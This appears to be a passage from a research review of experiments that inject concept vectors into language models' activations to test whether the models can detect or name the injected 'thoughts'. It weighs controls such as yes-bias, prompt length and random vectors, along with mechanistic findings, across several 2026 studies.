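One of Lederman and Mahowald's controls shows how easily such results can mislead. They injected the vector into a model while giving it a transcript in which a researcher asks a different model about injected thoughts, and asked whether that other model had received one. The transcript doesn't reveal the answer, so it provides no basis for answering yes.

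At many layers, the model answered yes about the other model as often as about itself. Injection at these layers seems to bias the model towards answering yes to this kind of question. At other layers, it answered yes far more often about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of "direct access", meaning that the model doesn't merely infer that an injection has happened.

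They then noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer than the one about the model itself. When they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, detection at the early layers was just as low, so prompt length could explain the gap. With a short prompt about another model, the rate of yes answers rose a lot, though it often stayed below the rate for the model itself. In the current version, they say the remaining gap supports direct access, but the results are too sensitive to the prompt for much confidence.

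All of these comparisons used the same vectors, so a detection rate depends on both the vector and the prompt. A low rate for "bread" in one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the "bread" vector.

Qwen also made false claims when asked other questions in the same format. At one of the best settings for detection, it claimed in 29 per cent of trials to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Both rates were below the detection rate at that layer, so a bias towards such claims probably explains some but not all of the detections.

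### A general shift towards "yes"

Some researchers have argued that in smaller models the bias explains everything. Their measure is the difference between the model's logits for the two answers,

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no})$$

which shows a shift even when the model still answers no.

*Introspection or confusion?*, a forum post, describes a simple version of the experiment in the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small. The injected vector was the difference between the model's activations for a greeting in capitals and for the same greeting in ordinary type. As the injection became stronger, $\Delta$ rose similarly for "Do you detect an injected thought?" and "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" At intermediate strengths, the model answered yes to the first question and no to the second, which would look like introspection if one counted only the answers. According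 to the post, the injection makes the model less sure of whatever it was going to say. Both questions normally get a firm no, so both move towards yes.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected vectors for ten concepts at eight layers and five strengths, then asked the model either a detection question (whether it had detected a thought) or a factual question whose answer is no. At the first layer and highest strength, $\Delta$ rose by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

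Any rise above the usual level counted as a detection, and by this measure accuracy at the strongest setting was 97.3 per cent. But the usual level was −3.96, so an average rise of 3.19 would not have changed the answer from no to yes.

A later forum test covered 14 open models from five families. It subtracts the effect of injection on factual questions from its effect on the detection question:

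$$\text{score} = \left(\Delta_{\text{detect}}^{\text{injected}} - \Delta_{\text{detect}}^{\text{clean}}\right) - \left(\Delta_{\text{fact}}^{\text{injected}} - \Delta_{\text{fact}}^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

The average score was 0.013, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.14 to 0.16. But individual models' scores were far from zero, with 4.14 for a small Qwen model and −2.83 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

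These scores are hard to interpret because the questions start at different levels. Suppose injection halves every $\Delta$. A detection question that starts at −4 rises by 2, to −2, and a factual question that starts at −8 rises by 4, to −4. The score is −2, although injection halved both. If the starting levels were swapped, the score would be +2, and the model would seem to introspect. The forum test found that the further a question started from zero, the more injection tended to move it toward zero. A fair comparison would need factual questions that start at the same $\Delta$ as the detection question.

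In another part of the same test, the question named a concept, and the injected vector was either for that concept or for a very different one. If the answer depended on what the vector encodes, the matching vector should have raised $\Delta$ more. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the 14 models.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a follow-up to the work on Llama 3.1 8B, repeats the objection for small models but says that it may not apply to sufficiently large ones. Lederman and Mahowald's results support this caution. In their two large models, injection rarely led to a yes answer to factual questions. A uniform shift towards yes can't explain why, in the intermediate layers, injection mostly lowered $\Delta$ for those questions but strongly raised it for the detection question, even on trials where the model ended up denying an injection.

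### Questions that "yes" can't answer

Asking questions that have no yes or no answer deals with the bias more reliably. Hahami and colleagues injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which had the stronger injected thought. They swapped the strengths so that a preference for one sentence number couldn't raise accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly up to 83 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When they injected into one of ten sentences and asked which, accuracy reached 88 per cent. Both results hold only for injections in the first few layers. For injections from about the middle of the model onward, accuracy was no better than chance.

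They call this partial introspection. The model can't compare the strengths by identifying the concept, because both sentences receive the same vector at different strengths. The task was still easier with some concepts than others. At certain settings, the model located the "Illusions" and "Origami" vectors perfectly.

Would a vector without any concept do as well? Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, a study from November 2026, compared concept vectors with random ones in OLMo 3 32B, a base model. The concept vectors came from the prompt "Here is a word:" followed by the word, minus the average for 99 other words, so they probably contain less of a plan to discuss it. The researchers scaled every vector to a fixed multiple of a typical activation's length and injected it into one of nine sentences. They then compared the model's answer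 with that of a linear probe trained on the same activations. With injections at layer 6, four times as long as a typical activation, the results were:

| Who locates the injection | Concept vectors | Random vectors | Guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model | 42.8% | 32.6% | 11.1% |
| A trained probe | 86.1% | 80.2% | 11.1% |

So most of the ability to locate an injection doesn't require a concept. The concept vectors did 10 points better, but that gap is uncertain because each kind of vector had only 60 lists of sentences, with one vector per list. Rubin and colleagues also point out that vectors scaled to the same relative length may not disrupt the model equally.

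The location of an injection is also easy to recover. Even in untrained networks with random weights, a probe picked the right sentence 31.5 per cent of the time after a very strong injection. The researchers conclude that a model could succeed at this task without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found the opposite for random vectors. It injected a vector at one of ten tokens in three smaller models, and the model could answer with a position or "none". Average accuracy for concept vectors was 44 to 66 per cent, depending on the model, but for random vectors of equal length it was below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the positions. The setup favours concept vectors, because the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for them and kept the 300 words that the models located most accurately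 in a preliminary test. Selecting random vectors in a similar way might have raised their score.

The option to answer "none" probably explains much of the disagreement. OLMo had to choose a sentence, so any trace of the injection could help. In the other study, the model first had to rule out "none" and then pick a position. That study found that separate attention heads handle these two steps: a group of "gate" heads affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads help select the position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their outputs from a run without injection, the model mostly stopped reporting positions, even though the router heads still carried information about the location. A random vector may therefore leave enough information to locate it without causing the model to report a change.

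### Concept information after the injection ends

The best evidence that an open model's answer can depend on content comes from *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers injected the vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, whose text was fixed. They then removed the vector and asked the question. The model therefore couldn't learn of the injection from its own steered output, and the vector couldn't act directly on the answer. Any information about the injection had to come from the stored activations from the first turn.

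Their vectors are closely related to difference-of-means directions. They contrasted prompts such as "Please talk about cats." with "Please talk about anything." and used the main axis of variation as the vector. All nine concepts share this contrast set, so every vector may include a component for "someone has requested a particular topic".

When they asked about an injected thought without any explanation, injection raised the probability that the model answered yes from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. After they added a document to the prompt that explained how a model might access its earlier activations and summarised Lindsey's results, injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

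Averaged over 16 versions of the prompt, random noise of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, while the concept vectors raised it by 21.1. In one version, the noise raised it by 10.9 points and the concept vectors by 45.1.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that such a control matches the length of the vectors but not how much they disrupt the model. If later layers dampen random vectors, as superposition suggests they would, a random vector disrupts the model less than a concept vector of the same length. A stricter control would scale the random vector until it changed the model's predictions as much as the concept vector does. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) did this for a "pain" vector in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the random vectors needed to be only 0.94 to 1.31 times as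 long as the pain vector. If that were also true in Qwen 32B, matching the disruption would hardly change the result, but nobody has shown that it is.

When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked about an injected thought in the standard wording, answers to factual questions with clear answers shifted by less than 0.2 points. But answers to four "confusing" questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with several of the documents they shifted more than answers to the detection question. The model's answers to these confusing questions are uncertain, so this looks like the loss of confidence described in the forum posts. With the document about introspection, answers to the detection question shifted by 39.1 points, more than for any confusing question, so confusion alone is unlikely to explain the main result.

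The researchers also tested naming. They gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts in random order and asked for the number of the injected one. A leftover tendency to write "cats" doesn't help the model choose the digit next to "cats". They read the answer from layer 62 of 64, because the signal weakened in the last layers, and measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the answer:

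$$I = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{injected concept})$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty in bits. The result is zero if the answer is unrelated to the injection and 3.17 bits if the answer is always right. The result was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it.

The mutual information can be 1.05 bits even if the model misidentifies most of the concepts. If a model always answered "programming" for five of the nine concepts and "truth" for the other four, it would be right for only two, but the mutual information would still be 0.99 bits. The real answers were similar. With the document, the model put "programming" or "truth" first about 75 per cent of the time, whatever the injection. It was almost always right for these two concepts and almost never for cats or bread. Its average accuracy over the nine concepts was about 30 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for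 guessing. The answers depend on what the vector encodes, but they may depend on something coarser than the label, such as whether the concept is technical.

Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the effects of steering persist. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point and claim only that the model can report which concept someone injected, not that it monitors its own states. Across 24 versions of the prompt, those that improved detection also tended to improve naming (correlation 0.68). In two larger models the correlation was weak and not significant, so detection and naming may not depend on a common ability.

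The prompt's effect varied just as much between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, largely because the model then reported an injection on nearly every trial.

Asking Qwen 32B the vaguer question of whether some concept "seems particularly salient" worked well even without a document. The shared component mentioned above could contribute to this result, because a vector that encodes "a particular topic" would make a yes more likely whatever the topic is, and the random noise has no such component. Steering with the average of the nine vectors, or with a vector for "please talk about a particular thing", would test this explanation.

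### Which parts of a vector trigger detection

Macar and colleagues injected vectors for 500 words into Gemma 3 27B. They divided the words into 242 that the model detected in at least 32 per cent of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They subtracted the mean vector of the second group from that of the first, which gave a difference-of-means direction made from concept vectors instead of texts. This direction nearly coincides with the main axis of the word vectors, which runs from confusion to factual knowledge.

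They split each vector into its component along this direction and the remainder, then swapped one part with that of a random word from the other group:

| Word vectors | Detected unchanged | With the component swapped | With the remainder swapped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Each swap moved the detection rate about halfway to the other group's rate. The component along the direction accounts for less than a fifth of the variance among the vectors, but it affected detection about as much as the rest of the vector did. So whether Gemma detects "bread" depends partly on how much "factual knowledge" the vector contains, even though the vector is labeled only "bread".

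This component might just push the model towards answering yes. Macar and colleagues tested this much as Lindsey had with his negated vectors. They took pairs of often-detected words, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. The model detected the injection in both directions for 23.3 per cent of these pairs, compared with 3.2 per cent for pairs of rarely detected words. A single "yes" direction therefore can't fully explain the detections. This result alone doesn't rule out a general loss of confidence, which would also work in both directions, but such a loss would have to depend strongly on the words.

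They then looked for the mechanism with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what part of a layer computes. They describe two groups of features. The "gate" features promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. A strong push along a vector, often in either direction, turns them off. The hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" come earlier in the model. Each responds to pushes in certain directions and slightly suppresses the gates. Some match the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the word is "granite". Others seem generic, such as features for interjections.

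This mechanism combines the two possibilities. Different contents activate different carriers, so detection depends partly on content, but many carriers feed into the same gates, which mostly respond to whether something has changed. The mechanism would also explain why Opus 4.1 detected negated word vectors about as well as ordinary ones.

Naming seems to use different parts of the model from detection. When the researchers switched off the gates' response to the injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Naming, which they measured by making the answer begin with a claim to have detected a thought, fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent under the same intervention. Detection also worked best with injections in the middle layers, whereas naming kept improving towards the later layers.

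Training as an assistant strongly affects the gates. The base version of Gemma reported injections about as often without one as with one. In OLMo, the ability to detect injections appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the assistant version of Gemma, detection at a moderate strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates often-detected from rarely detected words (a cosine of −0.09). It apparently affects how readily the model reports an internal state more than it affects which vectors are easy to detect.

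### Noticing a disturbance and reporting a concept

Questions about whether a vector was injected, where it was injected, or which injection was stronger have correct answers regardless of what the vector contains. An impure vector can make an injection easier or harder to notice, as in Gemma, but the answers can still be scored correctly.

Researchers dispute what such a success means. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which had detected injections with few false positives, also labelled these trials as injections. When they offered "the prompt" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the prompt trials from injections. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only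 detect anomalies in general.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a strange prompt changes the activations too, so the models may have access to the change but be confused about its source. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* goes further and counts detecting an internally caused change as introspection, if the report depends on the change and doesn't merely translate it into an answer. Purer vectors wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it isn't about what the vectors contain.

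Ferrara tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and their reports distinguished real interventions from sham ones no better than chance. In two of the models, a linear probe on the same activations detected whether there had been an intervention with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models' reports didn't reflect.

Naming is different because the researcher marks the answer against the vector's label, so even a negative result depends on that label. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, the injected "pain" vector changed about 83 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on a set of tasks, but the model named the condition in only 0.3 per cent of trials. This is a failure to report pain only if the vector encodes pain. It may mostly encode distressed wording or a medical topic, in which case there was little pain to report.

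*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which injects concepts into models that process both images and text, also compares each reported thought with an unrelated concept to measure how often a match would occur by chance. Better scoring of this kind guards against lucky guesses, but it can't show whether a vector is labeled correctly. The vector for "peace" might mostly contain abstractness, in which case "freedom" would be as accurate an answer as "peace".

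Even "apple" may be partly right. Every vector in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment subtracts the same baseline, so all 821 may share a component that none of the labels describe. When they injected the ten vectors that Qwen detected best, such as "editor", "winner" and "situation", its answers affirmed a special interest in fruits in 22.7 per cent of trials, whereas without an injection it answered that it had none. Perhaps any disturbance makes Qwen produce its default word. But if the shared component is related to fruit, "apple" is a partly accurate report that the grader marked as wrong. Injecting only the average of the 821 vectors would help to distinguish these explanations, especially if random vectors that Qwen detects equally often don't also lead to "apple".
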